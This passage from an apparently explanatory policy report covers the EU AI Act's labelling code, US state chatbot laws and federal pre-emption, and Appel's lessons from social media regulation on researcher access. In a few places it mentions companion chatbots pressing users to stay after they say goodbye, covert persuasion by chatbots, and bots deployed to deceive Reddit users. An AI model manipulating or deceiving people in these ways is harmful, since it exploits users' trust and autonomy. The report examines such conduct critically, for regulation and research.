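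Some of the late changes were important. According to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026), the final guidelines added exemptions from marking for translations and for output that stays inside closed business systems. A provider that had spent June preparing to mark its translations had done more than the law required. The guidelines also confirmed that public-interest text published on or after 2 August must carry a label, even if AI wrote it earlier. The transition period did not cover labels. If Berg's campaign had generated its August posts in July, it would have had less than two weeks to label them or have someone check them properly.

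Reed Smith thought companies that had prepared from the drafts would only need to refine their plans. The burden therefore fell mainly on those that had waited for the final text or lacked the resources to follow each draft. Nobody appears to have measured the financial cost. Legislators could avoid the problem by having a duty take effect a fixed number of months after the guidance appears, but companies that disliked the duty would then have a reason to slow the drafting.

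Other uncertainties will last longer. Slaughter and May ask whether the provider whose mark failed or the platform that carried the fake is liable if somebody strips the marks from it and spreads it widely. Faegre Drinker notes that robust marks for text remain limited and that cost alone does not excuse a provider, so much depends on how strictly each national authority enforces the duty. A duty that follows the state of the art is also less predictable. A watermark that satisfies an authority in 2026 may not satisfy it in 2029, even if the Act has not changed.

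The code also does not cover the notice that a chatbot must give the people it talks to. Companies have only the Commission's guidelines on that duty, although in the experiments, generated text was most persuasive in private conversation.

### New state laws every year

American states mostly keep their rules up to date by passing new statutes. A legislature can change any rule within the state's powers in a single session, and the courts review the new law if someone sues. This can be very fast, as with New York's ban on unsafe chatbot features for children, which takes effect nine weeks after the governor signed it.

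California has added new chatbot laws without fixing its 2018 bot law, which probably still misses disguised bots that tell the truth. A bill to revise that law stalled in 2025. The legislature passed a separate law on companion chatbots that year, and in September 2026 it added another on the dangers that chatbots pose to children. These newer laws respond to products that hardly anyone had in mind in 2018.

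The 2026 law partly avoids this problem, because developers must look for new dangers themselves and an outside auditor checks their compliance. Like the European approach, it combines a fixed duty with methods that can change, but the auditor's judgement will matter more than an official code.

State laws on companion chatbots differ mainly in whom and what they protect. Companies object that state rules conflict, but that is true only when one state requires what another forbids. The differences still add expense, because a small developer has to read a dozen definitions of a chatbot before it knows which laws apply. They also let legislators compare results between states, provided someone collects comparable figures on harm and compliance.

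Congress could replace the state laws with a national one, which lawyers call federal pre-emption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that led to the Justice Department's task force against state AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade a court that the law is invalid. The order also called for a federal statute that would override many state AI laws, but not those on child safety. Laws on children's chatbots are therefore less exposed to federal pressure than rules on campaign bots.

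A successful lawsuit removes a state's rule without replacing it. Pre-emption by Congress could do the same if the federal law set no standard. Pre-emption could also keep today's compromise in force for decades. Section 230, under which a court struck down one of California's deepfake laws, dates from 1996, before lawmakers were writing rules for generated video. A federal statute supplemented by a code that can be revised would reduce the differences between states and be less likely to become obsolete.

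### Lessons from social media

Regulators need evidence of a rule's effects to revise it, and the companies they regulate hold much of that evidence. *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* (Appel, 2024) compares generative AI with social media feature by feature to find out which lessons from regulating social media apply. Ruth Appel, a communication researcher at Stanford University who had worked on two research projects with Meta, argues that most of the differences are of degree. Both technologies record what users do, adapt to them, moderate content and make decisions in ways that are opaque.

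One lesson from social media is that companies' own rules did not always work, and lawmakers then proposed many new ones. Facebook's parent company set up an independent board to decide difficult moderation cases, but critics founded a rival "Real Facebook Oversight Board" to demand more independence and stronger regulation. Appel still finds useful precedents in the companies' efforts, including election integrity teams and milder penalties for rule-breaking, such as warnings and slower access. AI companies have since adopted several of these measures.

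Appel also suggests that starting early can save time later. The AI Act might have taken longer to cover general-purpose models if legislators had not already been working on other kinds of machine learning. A legislature that has begun work on a subject has staff and definitions ready when the technology changes, which is a modest argument for early rules.

The most important lesson is about outside researchers' access to data. Facebook and TikTok created data interfaces for researchers, and academics worked with Meta on a large study of Facebook and Instagram during an election. Appel calls these efforts helpful but imperfect. Researchers at several institutions had trouble gaining or keeping access, and in 2022 they founded a coalition to defend independent research. Appel recommends that access programmes have enough staff and money, stable interfaces, privacy protection and permission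 for researchers to publish. She also supports "safe harbours", which would protect legitimate researchers from legal action, and compulsory audits like those in the Digital Services Act.

Some of the differences between social media and AI chatbots that Appel listed in 2024 have since narrowed. Social media companies relied on advertising while AI companies mostly sold subscriptions, but some chatbots now show sponsored content. Appel also observed that chatbots, unlike a social media feed, usually stop until the user asks for more. Some companion apps have behaved more like the feed, pressing people to stay after they had said goodbye.

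Privacy is a harder difference to dismiss. Researchers who study public posts collect what people chose to show others, while those who receive chatbot transcripts may read about a stranger's illness or marriage. Removing the name may not help if the conversation itself identifies the person. But outside scrutiny is also more necessary for chatbots, because nobody else sees the conversation. As Appel notes, moderation usually happens before the user sees anything, so even the user may not know that the answer was changed.

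Researchers can get some evidence without reading strangers' conversations, but each method misses something:

| Method | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Test accounts | How a chatbot replies to a set script | How it treats someone it has known for a year |
| Conversations donated by users | What happens in long relationships | People who are unwilling to share them, perhaps including those most affected |
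| A chatbot built by researchers | Effects on people who have agreed to take part | What commercial chatbots are doing |
| Totals supplied by the company | How common a behaviour is | Anything the company did not count or disclose |

The audit of companion apps' farewells used test accounts, and the eight-week experiment on covert persuasion used a chatbot that the researchers had built, so neither needed transcripts from a company. Companies' own experiments may be the best evidence on users' long relationships with AI systems. A company that has tested two kinds of farewell on a million users, for example, knows which one keeps people talking, and it could give researchers the totals without releasing any conversations. Regulators would need the power to demand these results, since companies have little reason to volunteer unflattering ones.

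The transparency code gives independent researchers free, unlimited use of signatories' detectors. Researchers can use them to estimate how much public text comes from a particular provider, but not to learn what its chatbot said in private or whether anyone changed their mind.

Safe harbours suit chatbot research, because researchers who run test accounts may be breaking a company's terms of use. The protection would need limits, because research can also involve deceiving people who never agreed to take part, as when University of Zurich researchers sent bots to Change My View. A law could protect researchers who test a chatbot with invented users while leaving them liable for experiments on real people without consent.
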